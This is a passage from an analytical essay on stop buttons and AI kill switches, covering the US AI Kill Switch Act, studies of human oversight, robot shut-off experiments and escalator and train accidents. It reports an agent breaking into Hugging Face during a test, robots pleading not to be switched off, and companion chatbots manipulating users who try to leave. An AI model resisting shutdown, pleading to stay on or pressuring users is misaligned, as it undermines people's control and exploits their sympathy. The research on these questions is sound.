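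The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power.

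The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after a serious incident. The bill's definition includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a system's pursuit of goals its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during structured testing don't count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach that preceded the bill began inside such a test. In that breach, an agent built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

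Unusually, the bill would require a company to confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out an order, and the department would verify this by audit, inspection or technical records. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The department would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a system down or moving an essential service to a backup, which are closer to a controlled stop than to a sudden loss of power. Users would be notified of an order where practicable, but they would not get a stop control of their own.

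Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. At the end of November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't pass by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who hopes that the new Democratic majorities will advance the bill. A separate Senate proposal had poor prospects in September, when *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that none of three AI bills had a timetable for a vote.

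### Forty instruments and no required user test

Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it is running. The others mostly concern stopping a service or its use. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content.

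None of the seven is complete by Perez's standard. They don't establish how several companies should coordinate a stop, what the companies must preserve or who may approve a restart. Coordination matters because an agent's program and its model may run on different companies' servers, so stopping one can leave the other running. Vietnam's law divides the responsibilities most fully. Developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and users must record and report it.

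None of the halting provisions that Perez reproduces from the seven instruments requires testing a stop with the people who would use it. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against measures defined in advance, but it doesn't specify that an overseer must try to stop the system during those tests. A provider could probably satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a button that engineers had tested but no future overseer had tried to find.

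Perez's count also leaves out some rules that matter to ordinary users, because he excludes measures that stop a service for only one person. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require a provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington prohibit operators of companion chatbots from discouraging a user who wants to take a break. The exclusion makes sense in a study of how to halt dangerous systems, but these rules are closer to what a person at home needs than a minister's power to suspend a service.

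### The objection that a button shifts blame

A required stop button can make someone look responsible for a system they had no real chance of controlling. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had little time to make sense of a confusing situation.

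In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are largely unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect. Officials can still point to the human overseer as a reason to trust a flawed algorithm.

Suppose a recruiter oversees software that rejects 300 applicants a day, which leaves her 84 seconds for each in a seven-hour day. The software gives lower scores to people with gaps in their careers, but the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of cases. Her stop button works, but she has almost no way of knowing when to press it. If an applicant later sues, the software company can say it provided a stop button, and the employer can say the recruiter was responsible for using it.

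Legal responsibility can also shift to a company that is less able to stop the system. Perez explains that under the AI Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model.

Elish worked from selected cases, and Green wrote mainly about people who review automated decisions rather than people who shut machines down. Neither shows that removing stop buttons would make anyone safer. Their criticism is a reason not to treat a button's presence as proof that a person could have used it in time.

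### Writing the duty as a performance test

Perez proposes that any physical equipment an agent controls should have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use without credentials or technical knowledge. This would help the child in the kitchen with the overheating oven. But like the existing rules, the proposal specifies what the manufacturer has to install, so a manufacturer could comply without checking whether children notice the control.

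A law could instead specify what users must be able to do. American rules on child-resistant packaging already work this way. Most young children in a test group must fail to open the package, and at least 90% of a group of older adults must succeed within set times. Similarly, people should be able to use a stop control quickly in an emergency and should seldom set it off by accident.

For an AI agent, a rule might require that at least 95% of first-time users halt it before a staged harm occurs and then correctly say whether it has stopped. If 59 randomly chosen users all succeeded, a regulator could be 95% confident that the true success rate was at least 95%. If one user failed, the regulator would need to test 93 users in total to reach the same conclusion.

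The test has to begin with a problem, without telling people to press stop. Otherwise it would measure only how quickly they reach the control and how quickly the system halts, and leave out noticing the problem and deciding to act. The recruiter's button would fail such a test because few overseers would detect the biased pattern. The company would then have to improve the warning or stop relying on a human overseer as its safeguard.

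Green wanted government agencies to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Feng and colleagues recommend that AI safety institutes and outside evaluators check whether required interface features exist and behave as expected. They also call for studies of the effects on users, because earlier rules on manipulative website design showed that interface regulation can backfire.

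A performance test would have its own weaknesses. Companies could design for the staged emergency and neglect others, so evaluators would need to vary the scenarios and keep some secret. Participants who expect trouble are likely to notice it sooner than a user who is busy cooking dinner. Apps are also updated frequently, and a redesign could move the stop button a week after the app passed, so the rule would need to specify which changes require a new test.

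## What laboratory experiments show about stop buttons and switching off robots

Most laboratory experiments on stopping machines have measured either how fast people can hit a button or how readily they will switch off a robot when asked. The button experiments come largely from factory safety research in the 1970s and 1980s, and the robot experiments from psychologists and designers working since 2007.

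### Reaching the button

A worker programming an industrial robot may stand within range of its arm, holding a teach pendant, a portable control box with an emergency stop button. In the 1980s, manufacturers put the button on the front, sides or top of the box, and no experiment had shown which position was best. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989), a study for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, compared ten button positions and two diameters, half an inch and one inch.

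Twelve men aged 21 to 30 each watched a robot repeat a task while holding three fingers on a touch pad. When the robot's arm moved erratically, they let go of the pad and hit the stop button. A timer ran from the release to the press, so it recorded how long each man took to reach and press the button, but not how long he took to notice the fault. Each man made 60 stops, three for every combination of button position and size.

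The fastest positions were all on the front of the pendant, where the one-inch button took 0.110 to 0.121 seconds to reach. The slowest combination, a half-inch button on the left side, took 0.169 seconds. Collins thought the hand could go straight to a button on the front but had to change direction to reach one on an edge. He recommended putting the stop on the same face as the other keys and making it wider than half an inch.

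The larger button was quicker in all ten positions, but on average it saved only about a hundredth of a second, well under the limit that Fitts's law sets. Shape also seems to matter little. Collins kept it constant because Dalby and Price had found in a 1978 study of detonators for safety vests that button shape had no significant effect on reach time.

These savings are much smaller than the time people need to realise that something is wrong. In a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, participants pressed a pendant button that should have made a robot rise, but the robot moved toward them instead. They pressed stop an average of 0.53 seconds after the movement began. At a teaching speed of 14 centimetres a second, the arm would travel about 7 centimetres in that time. If the response were two standard deviations slower than average, it would travel about 20 centimetres. At the same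 speed, the difference in response time between the best and worst buttons in the pendant study would add less than one centimetre.

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) treats a stop as a decision followed by a hand movement. The person may stop a real threat, leave a safe movement alone, miss a threat or stop the robot for nothing. Fitts's law gives the time for the hand movement. In a pilot experiment with nine men, the distance the robot arm travelled before the stop rose linearly with its speed, as one would expect if people took about the same time to stop it at any speed. This is a good argument for making robots move slowly near people, although the paper calls the safety interpretation of its results difficult.

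Some people don't respond at all, and an average response time doesn't show this. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* therefore also counted how often its nine participants failed to react to an unexpected movement. For someone standing between a robot arm and a wall, failing to react once matters far more than reacting a few hundredths of a second slower.

### The trouble with guards

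A raised ring or a cover around a stop button prevents accidental presses but also gets in the way of deliberate ones. In a 1986 experiment on common arrangements of emergency buttons, people responded faster on average to an unguarded button than to a guarded one, and failed to press it less often. A three-inch mushroom-shaped button also did better than an unguarded seven-eighths-inch button. Redesigning the surface of the mushroom head significantly reduced missed presses under adverse conditions.

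The missed presses are probably the more important result. A slightly slower press usually still works, but a missed one has to be repeated, and a person who doesn't realise that it failed may not try again.

Whether a guard is worthwhile depends on the number of false activations it prevents as well as the number of needed stops it spoils. It pays for itself if

F × C > N × m × H,

where F is the number of false activations it prevents in a year, C is the cost of each, N is the number of stops people really need in a year, m is the share of those that the guard causes to fail or come too late, and H is the harm each time that happens.

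Suppose workers in a workshop bump an unguarded stop button 12 times a year, and each bump costs $50 in lost production. A guard would save $600 a year. But if they need the button once every five years, and the guard makes one in ten of those stops fail at a cost of $100,000 per failure, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, and the workshop would be better off without it. If each bump instead ruined a $500 batch, the guard would save $6,000 a year and be worth fitting.

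The button experiments help estimate only one of these five quantities, m, because nobody in them was doing ordinary work near the button and could have bumped it. They can therefore show a guard's drawbacks but not its benefit in preventing accidental presses. An escalator operator would also have to consider that a false activation can hurt someone, since a sudden stop may throw riders off balance.

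For most software, C is small. A dialogue box that asks "Are you sure you want to stop?" is a guard in this sense, but when an AI agent can resume its work, the box protects the user from little more than a moment's annoyance. The agent may also keep acting while she reads the question, so it is better to ask for confirmation before a restart than before a stop.

Engineers at IDEC, a company that makes emergency stop switches, also made their newest switch harder to reset by accident. *Ergonomic Operational Requirements of Emergency Stop Switches*, by Matsumoto, Takeshita and colleagues, compares it with older designs. On some older switches, an accidental knock could turn the latched button and release it. The new switch has a sloping ramp inside, so a person has to twist the button firmly past a point of resistance to release it. The new design also prevents someone from pushing the button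 just far enough to open the contacts without latching it, which was possible on an older switch.

The new switch also gives a stronger click. On both designs, the force needed to push the button rises and then drops suddenly as the button locks, and the user feels this drop as a click. In the older design, the internal spring force makes this drop less sudden. Matsumoto and colleagues expect the sharper click to let people feel that the stop has worked, which would help with the last of the six steps, confirming the halt. That is plausible, and a phone could do something similar by vibrating once the agent has stopped. But the paper reports measurements of the switch, not of people using it, and IDEC has an interest in the result. An independent experiment would have to show that people with the clearer click make fewer failed presses or recognise them sooner.

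### Hesitating over a robot

Even a person who has found the switch and knows how to use it may not want to. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), participants spent eight minutes playing the code-breaking game Mastermind with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot from another room. It made clever suggestions to some participants and poor ones to others. It also either asked politely whether it could make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

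The instructions warned participants that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, the experimenter told them by walkie-talkie to switch the robot off. It immediately began pleading to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

All the participants switched the robot off, but some took much longer than others. The analysis covered 38 people and excluded 11 more because of a software error and procedural problems.

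| Robot's behaviour | Participants | Average time to switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Clever and agreeable | 8 | 34.5 seconds |
| Poor at the game but agreeable | 11 | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever but disagreeable | 8 | 15.3 seconds |
| Poor at the game and disagreeable | 11 | 11.8 seconds |

Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so nearly all of the delay came before people started turning it. A delay of 34.5 seconds would use up most of the 40 seconds that the owner of the wedding photos had.

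The size of the effect is uncertain. Times in the slowest group had a standard deviation of 23 seconds, and with only eight people, one or two very slow participants could account for much of the difference. Bartneck and colleagues urge "great care" with the results. The timing also included the robot's pleading, so some people may simply have waited for it to finish talking.

The robot pleaded with every participant, so the experiment can't show what effect the pleading had. Briggs and Scheutz reported in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* that a robot's spoken protests and shows of distress could change how people behaved. A later experiment tested this idea with an off switch and included a group whose robot stayed silent.

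### What a plea changes

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes that experiment. It had 85 participants, nearly all of them students, with an average age of 23. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering its questions about personal preferences. The robot chatted and joked with half of them and stuck to the task with the others. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot."

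For 43 participants, the robot begged not to be switched off and said it was scared that it would not brighten up again. Thirteen of them (30%) left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot said nothing. The style of the conversation also varied within each group, but it had no significant effect on the choice. The plea was the only difference between the groups, so it almost certainly caused the gap. With 43 people, the true share who would leave the robot on after hearing the plea could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%.

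Some of the 14 people who left the robot on gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether the interaction would go on, two were afraid of doing something wrong and one was surprised by the plea. Most of these people therefore had no trouble working out what to do, but thought that switching the robot off would be unkind.

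Among those who did try to switch it off, people who heard the plea waited 10.0 seconds on average before first touching the control, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who didn't hear it. Horstmann and colleagues started the clock after the robot had finished speaking, so the delay doesn't include time people spent politely letting it finish. Unexpectedly, people whose robot had been businesslike before it pleaded waited longest, at 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for those whose robot had joked with them. The researchers suggest that an impersonal machine's sudden show of fear puzzled people, who needed time to make sense of it. People with strongly negative attitudes toward robots took about as long with the plea as without it.

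Many participants in the experiment also had trouble switching the robot off. The instructor had shown each of them the button and explained that a short press makes the robot report its status, while holding the button down shuts it off. Of the 71 people who later tried to switch the robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt, including eight who needed between four and seven. Eleven people needed help from the experimenter, and one participant had completely forgotten how to do it.

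The participants were young, educated and in no danger, and they had seen the control within the previous hour or so, but about half of them failed at the first try. Many phones, speakers and toys also respond differently to a short and a long press. Like other guards, this design prevents accidental shutdowns, but it also seems to make many deliberate attempts fail. It also conflicts with the rule that a single action must trigger an emergency stop. Because the recorded waiting times end at the first touch, they understate how long the robot stayed on.

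The closest follow-up, *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), involved 106 students in Hungary. This time the experimenter explicitly told them beforehand to turn the robot off when the task ended. As they were about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) did not switch it off at that point, and participants took 19.6 seconds on average to decide.

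That 33% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do. The experimenter, who was sitting behind a partition in the same room, then assured them that they could turn the robot off without harming it. Many of the 35 may have been asking for guidance rather than taking the robot's side. The study also had no group with a silent robot, so it doesn't show how many people would have hesitated anyway.

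One experiment tested whether having been in charge of a robot affects people's willingness to switch it off. Some students had directed the robot across a board of picture tiles, some had worked with it as equals, and others had only talked to it. Between 28% and 36% of each group left the robot on, with no significant difference between the groups, but those who had been in charge were quicker to reject its plea to stay on. Students who felt more tension after the plea were more likely to leave the robot on.

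Oddly, nobody left the robot on in 2007. With no refusals among 38 people, the true refusal rate under those conditions was very probably below 8%, far from the 30% and 33% in the later studies. The wording of the instruction explains at most part of the difference, since the Hungarian students also had clear orders. But they received theirs before the task, whereas the 2007 participants heard theirs just before the plea. Nao also has a whole humanoid body, while iCat is mostly a face. No experiment has varied these details one at a time.

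### Gentler shutdowns and robots that converse

People can also react badly to the way a robot stops. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while a robotic arm leaned in as if interested. A researcher then asked them to press the arm's power switch to "prevent overheating". For half the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, while for the other half it slowly folded in on itself before the power went off.

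Of the 20 students who saw the collapse, 17 described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only three of the 20 who saw the arm fold up used such terms, and most of the others said it was going to sleep or returning to its place. One of the three thought the arm had broken down, so a graceful movement doesn't necessarily show people that a machine is off.

The students saw the movement only after they had pressed the switch, so it can't have affected their willingness to press it. But a person who has watched a machine "die" may be slower to stop it the next time. The folding arm also struck students as more likeable and more intelligent, qualities that went with longer hesitation in the 2007 experiment. Only a study of repeated stops could show which influence is stronger.

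The folding movement would be a mistake in an emergency because it keeps the motors running, and the arm could fold onto a trapped hand. A household robot could reasonably fold its arm when someone uses the ordinary off switch and still stop abruptly when someone hits the emergency stop.

In the Nao experiments, the robot's plea was a fixed sentence. A language model could tailor its plea to the conversation, perhaps by mentioning the user's children or plans they had made together. Some commercial chatbots already pressure people who try to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers sent goodbye messages to AI companion apps and collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each platform. They identified six manipulative tactics, including suggesting that the chatbot would suffer if the user left, pressing the user with questions and ignoring the goodbye. A language model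 wrote the user's side of these conversations, so they don't show how people respond.

Experiments give mixed hints about whether robots make people feel obligation or empathy. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), participants worked with a robot that used a language model to make small talk, and some felt obliged to answer. One of them, whose longest exchange lasted nine turns, wanted to get it over with by the end. *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025) found that neither a robot body nor an empathetic tone was particularly effective at drawing empathy from its 30 participants. Average empathy scores in the four conditions ranged from 24.1 to 25.7, but with so few people in each condition, the study could have detected only a large effect.

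No one in these three studies was asked to switch a machine off. The studies don't show whether an improvised plea would deter people more than a scripted one, or whether people who talk to chatbots every day have stopped taking such pleas seriously.

A stop button that bypasses the model can end the run before the model produces a plea to stay on.

### What participants know that users don't

The reach times in the pendant study are close to the fastest that people can manage, because the men were prepared for a fault. The experimenter had told them that the robot was newly installed and prone to malfunctions, and each of them had practised 20 emergency stops before the measurements began. They knew exactly where the button was, and their fingers were already on the touch pad. A home user may see her first fault after a year of uneventful use, with her phone in another room.

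The study may also underestimate the benefit of putting the button in a good position. Moving it to the front saved a few hundredths of a second for men who didn't have to look for it. A first-time user might take several seconds to find a button on the side, or might not find it at all. Testing whether people can find a control requires participants who don't know where it is, so each person can be tested only once. The study's sixty repetitions per person made the timing more precise but ruled out that kind of test.

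In the robot experiments, the experimenter decided when the robot should be switched off. Participants did not have to notice trouble or decide that it justified a stop, which are two of the hardest steps, but many still took ten seconds or more to switch the robot off.

Nothing bad happened to people who left the robot running, so the result doesn't show that a third of people would obey a dangerous robot that begged to stay on. In terms of the wager described earlier, stopping the robot would have avoided almost no harm, so even slight pity was enough to change the decision. The plea would probably have mattered much less if the robot had been crushing someone's hand. The result is more relevant to slow or uncertain harms, such as a companion app that keeps a teenager awake, where there is no single moment when the need to stop is obvious.

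The presence of researchers affects behaviour too. When the robot in the 2018 experiment stayed silent, 41 of 42 people tried to switch it off, although the voice had only said that they could. Students in a laboratory tend to do what the experimenter seems to want. At home nobody tells people they may switch a robot off, and in public they also have to act in front of strangers. Experimenters can imitate some of these conditions with a convincing cover story, but it would be unethical to put people in real danger to see who presses the button.

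## What accident investigations show about stops in public places and cars

In February 2026, a security camera at a railway station near Boston filmed an accident similar to one in which a person chokes beside a stop button while others walk past. No ethics board would approve an experiment that staged this.

### Twenty-two minutes at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The machinery caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past him before anyone called for help, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. The Boston Globe, cited by Perez, put the delay at about 20 minutes.

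An employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) pressed the red stop button at 5:21, more than 22 minutes after the fall. Hoodline's *MBTA Chief Reacts After Davis Square Escalator Death* (2026) reports that by then the escalator had pulled the clothing in so far that rescuers thought they might have to take the machine apart. McCluskey died ten days later.

The button evidently worked, and MBTA crews who inspected the escalator afterwards reported no mechanical problems. All of the delay came before anyone reached for the control. That fits the prediction that when stops fail, people lose most of the time in noticing and deciding. It fits less well with the prediction that people will quickly stop a machine when they can see the fault, because a man was lying in plain view.

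Indifference can't be the whole explanation, because the Globe reported that two people pulled briefly at McCluskey before moving on. They tried to help but didn't stop the escalator. Pulling someone's arm is an obvious response, whereas connecting a person on the floor with a button on the escalator takes a moment's thought. The Globe also reported that riders passed on the staircase alongside, so some of them may never have had the button in front of them.

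Hoodline reports social psychologists' usual explanation, the bystander effect, in which people are unsure whether they are looking at an emergency and assume somebody else will deal with it. This is plausible but incomplete. Perez cites a study of security footage from several countries in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. But a fight is easy to interpret, whereas a man lying at the foot of an escalator at five in the morning could look drunk or asleep, and a passer-by on the stairs might not see that his shirt was caught.

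Twelve people is also a small sample. If each had an independent 10% chance of pressing the button, all 12 would still walk past in 28% of such incidents. Passers-by influence one another, so the true probability is harder to calculate, but the footage doesn't show that riders never use these buttons. It also can't show what any of the 12 saw or believed.

### A second rescue on the same escalator

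The public didn't learn how long McCluskey had lain there until May, after NBC Boston reporters obtained the footage. His mother and sister first saw it when the reporters showed it to them. The MBTA then began a campaign on digital signs in its stations. According to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*, the signs showed riders where the red buttons are and advised them to press one and call 911 in an emergency.

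The Nightly's *Escalator accident* also quotes the authority's statement that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency". This tells ordinary riders that they are allowed to press the stop button, which a sign giving only its location does not.

WHDH (2026) reported that a woman fell backwards on the same escalator on 31 July, her clothing got caught, and the person ahead of her hit the emergency stop. According to Perez, the button was pressed within about two minutes. The woman injured her hand and, Axios (2026) reported, went to hospital.

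The signs may not explain the difference. People in Boston had also learned about the button from news coverage of the February footage, and the rider who pressed it in July may have seen the news, the signs, both or neither. The situations also differed, because the July rescuer was on the escalator when the woman fell, whereas many of the February riders came across a man who was already down.

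Riders in Boston had also pressed these buttons long before any campaign. In September 2021, an escalator at Back Bay station ran backwards and injured nine people. One passenger told NECN that she knew there was a stop button, looked for it, "slammed it down and held it until it stopped". She didn't have to remember a procedure, and she could tell from the steps whether the stop had worked. Ten years earlier, an escalator at the same station failed during a victory parade for the Boston Bruins ice hockey team, and someone pressed the stop button, according to NBC10 Boston. Both failures left people screaming and piled on top of one another, so bystanders could see it was an emergency, which is harder to tell when a man appears to be asleep.

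In June 2026, the fire department in neighbouring Cambridge mentioned in City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) that passers-by had pressed the stop button during an entrapment the week before. That brings the total to five escalator emergencies, three before the footage became public and two after. Only one of them went on for a long time without anyone pressing the button. Even if nothing had changed in May, that case would have had a three-in-five chance of being in the earlier group. The events are therefore consistent with the campaign having worked or having had no effect.

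The MBTA could learn more by putting up the signs in some stations months before others and comparing how quickly people stop the escalators after a fall. It would also need to count needless stops, because the signs could increase those as well.

### Why Washington kept its buttons quiet

Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise the emergency buttons on its escalators because officials worried that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. Perez, citing a March 1989 Washington Post report, writes that the authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

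The officials' fear was reasonable, because an emergency stop is abrupt. Hiding the button prevents some false activations, but it also makes people less likely to use the button when they need it. Putting a guard over a button involves a similar tradeoff, although here people are held back by not knowing about the button.

In an invented example, a transit system prevents 200 prank stops a year by not publicizing its escalator stop buttons. One prank in 50 would injure somebody, at an average cost of $20,000, so the silence saves $80,000 a year. The system also has five serious entrapments a year. In one of every ten, nobody stops the escalator in time because nobody knows about the button, and each of those failures costs $1 million on average. The silence therefore costs $500,000 a year, and it would break even only if it prevented 1,250 pranks a year.

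A real authority would have trouble estimating these numbers, and its errors would probably favor hiding the button. Pranks happen often, and staff have to deal with every one. Preventable deaths are rare, and until one happens, a hidden button appears to do no harm. This may be part of the reason Washington changed its policy only after a death.

An authority can also reduce the harm of a false activation without hiding the stop button. For ordinary stops, Washington's escalators had a "glide stop", which brought the steps to a gentle halt within 60 inches. Using it for emergency stops too would make a prank much less dangerous, but it could make a real entrapment worse. At a typical speed of half a metre per second, slowing evenly over that distance takes about six seconds, and the escalator could pull in another metre and a half of a trapped scarf in that time.

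Fines are another remedy. London's railway byelaws forbid anyone to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", and a court can fine a person who does. The exception should protect an honest mistake, but a rider who is only half sure that something is wrong might not know that, and a notice about a penalty gives them another reason not to press the button. Pranksters are also hard to catch, since anyone nearby could have pressed the button. Perez cites a 1997 case against the department store Saks, in which a Maryland court declined to infer that the operator was at fault. Responsibility was hard to trace because anyone could press the button.

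Staff who know the button well can help, but they have to be present and paying attention. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes a rider's fall in May 2026, after which a station manager took about 57 seconds to stop the escalator. That was far faster than at Davis station, but still a long time for someone whose clothing is tightening. When an inspector visited afterwards, the manager on duty had not heard about the injury.

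### Passengers who pulled the alarm and saw nothing happen

Railways have worried about false alarms for much longer than escalator operators have. A passenger alarm handle from 1933 carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. In 2018, one British rail operator still recorded 219 malicious activations, about four a week.

That figure is hard to interpret without the number of genuine alarms. If the operator had received 20 genuine alarms in the same year (an invented number), only about 8% of all alarms would have been genuine. Staff who receive mostly false alarms have good reason to check before they act, but a passenger in a smoke-filled carriage may hear nothing while staff check.

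The alarm on a modern British train also does less than many passengers probably expect. At a platform it applies the brakes. Between stations, as Perez explains, it only alerts the driver, who can stop at once or continue to a platform so that people can get off safely. The design makes sense, because stopping a burning train in a tunnel does not make it safe. But the handle's effect depends on where the train is, and a frightened passenger who pulls it between stations may not know that it won't apply the brakes.

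In August 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out at the ends of the carriages and down onto the track. Perez reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that fear had spread because passengers "perceived little or no response" and could see no staff.

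Much the same thing happened on a larger scale at Clapham Common station on 5 May 2023. The train had stopped with two of its six cars in the tunnel and four at the platform. Of an estimated 500 people on board, around 100 got themselves out. The investigators considered the failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park a possible underlying factor.

These passengers completed more of the six steps than anyone who walked past McCluskey. They noticed the trouble, decided to act, found the alarm and used it correctly, and the equipment worked as designed. The attempt failed at the last step, confirmation, where Norman's gulf of evaluation lies. Nobody told the passengers that the driver had received the alarm, and the closed doors suggested that he hadn't.

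Their conclusion had some logic to it. Before trains had radios, railway workers warned approaching drivers with small explosive charges clipped to the rail. A London rule book from 1898 required a driver who heard one to stop, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Passengers at Holland Park and Clapham Common applied the same principle, although nobody had taught it to them. If they had known that the driver was already dealing with the smoke, staying in the carriage would have seemed much safer.

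A light beside the handle could show that the alarm had reached the driver, and a recorded voice could say, "The driver has received your alarm. The train is going to the next platform." This would take a few seconds, and the driver wouldn't have to leave the controls. Both the light and the message would have to be accurate. If the light came on whenever someone pulled the handle, passengers couldn't tell from it whether the driver had noticed the alarm.

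Nobody can say how many people would have stayed put if they had received such a message. Smoke alone might have driven some out, and locked doors frighten people even when the loudspeaker is working. About 400 passengers at Clapham Common did not evacuate themselves, and an investigation focused on the escapes reveals less about why they waited. Still, the same sequence of smoke, alarm, apparent silence and escape occurred on two trains ten years apart, so it is hard to dismiss the silence as a factor.

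If a parent taps to stop a shopping agent and the app doesn't show that it received the tap, she might cancel the payment card, change the password and unplug the speaker, which is the equivalent of climbing out onto the track.

### The engine button that ignored a short press

Drivers turn off the engine every day, but almost always when the car is stationary, and in an emergency they have little time to do it. On 28 August 2009, Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving three members of his family near San Diego in a Lexus that a dealer had lent him. The car accelerated and wouldn't slow down. A passenger called the emergency services and said that the accelerator was stuck and the brakes weren't working. The car crashed at a speed that witnesses put above 100 miles per hour, and all four people died. Investigators found that the dealer had fitted a floor mat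 from a different Lexus model and that the mat had probably trapped the accelerator pedal.

Nobody survived to say what Saylor tried. The car's design does show what a driver in his position would run into.

The driver would brake first. In most petrol cars of that period, vacuum from the engine multiplied the force of the driver's foot on the brake. An engine at full throttle produces very little vacuum, so pumping the pedal a few times uses up the reserve. In earlier tests of the same model, engineers from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had needed more than 150 pounds of force on the pedal to stop the car, compared with about 30 pounds normally. A driver who meets that resistance could easily conclude that the brakes have failed.

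Next he might try to switch off the engine. In an older car he would turn the key, as he did at the end of every trip. The Lexus had a button instead. A short press turned the engine off when the car was parked, but when it was moving he had to hold the button down for three seconds, and nothing on the dashboard indicated this. People in a hurry naturally jab at buttons that don't respond, but repeated quick presses would not turn the engine off, because each release restarted the three-second count.

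At 100 miles per hour, a car covers about 134 metres in three seconds. The driver would have to hold the button throughout, probably with only one hand on the wheel and with no sign that holding it was the right thing to do.

Shifting into neutral would disconnect the engine from the wheels. But the lever moved through a stepped slot, and a driver who had borrowed the car that day and had never used neutral at speed could miss the position. If he did find it, the engine would race loudly, which might sound like a new fault.

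Saylor was an experienced driver who drove fast as part of his job, but he probably didn't know an arbitrary detail of how one manufacturer's button worked. Such a detail is hard to learn in an emergency, and experience with other cars would have led him to expect the button to work differently.

The three-second press was meant to prevent a passenger's elbow or a child's finger from switching off the engine on a motorway, where the driver would soon lose the power assistance for the brakes and steering. But it worked only if the driver already knew how long to hold the button. About half of the students who tried the long press on the robot Nao failed at their first try, even after a demonstration.

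In 2011 the engineering society SAE International published J2948, a recommended practice intended to make keyless ignition controls more alike, but manufacturers do not have to follow it. That December, NHTSA proposed a binding rule under which holding the button for half a second would shut down a moving car. At 100 miles per hour, a car travels about 22 metres in that time, compared with 134 metres during a three-second hold. The agency expected the change to cost the whole industry less than $500,000 a year.

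More than a decade later, NHTSA had not turned that proposal into a final rule, so each manufacturer still decided how long drivers had to hold the button. Congress passed a law on keyless ignition in 2021, but it addressed the danger of drivers leaving a quiet car running and filling their homes with carbon monoxide.

Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, changed its own design. The owner's manuals of many later models say that a driver can stop the engine in an emergency by holding the button for at least two seconds or by pressing it briefly three times or more in a row. Counting repeated presses as a request to stop is a good idea because a driver who has never read the manual is likely to press the button repeatedly anyway, while an elbow is much less likely to. A designer who knows how people behave when a control doesn't seem to work can therefore make the button easier to use in a panic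 and still hard to set off by mistake.

### The stops that nobody investigates

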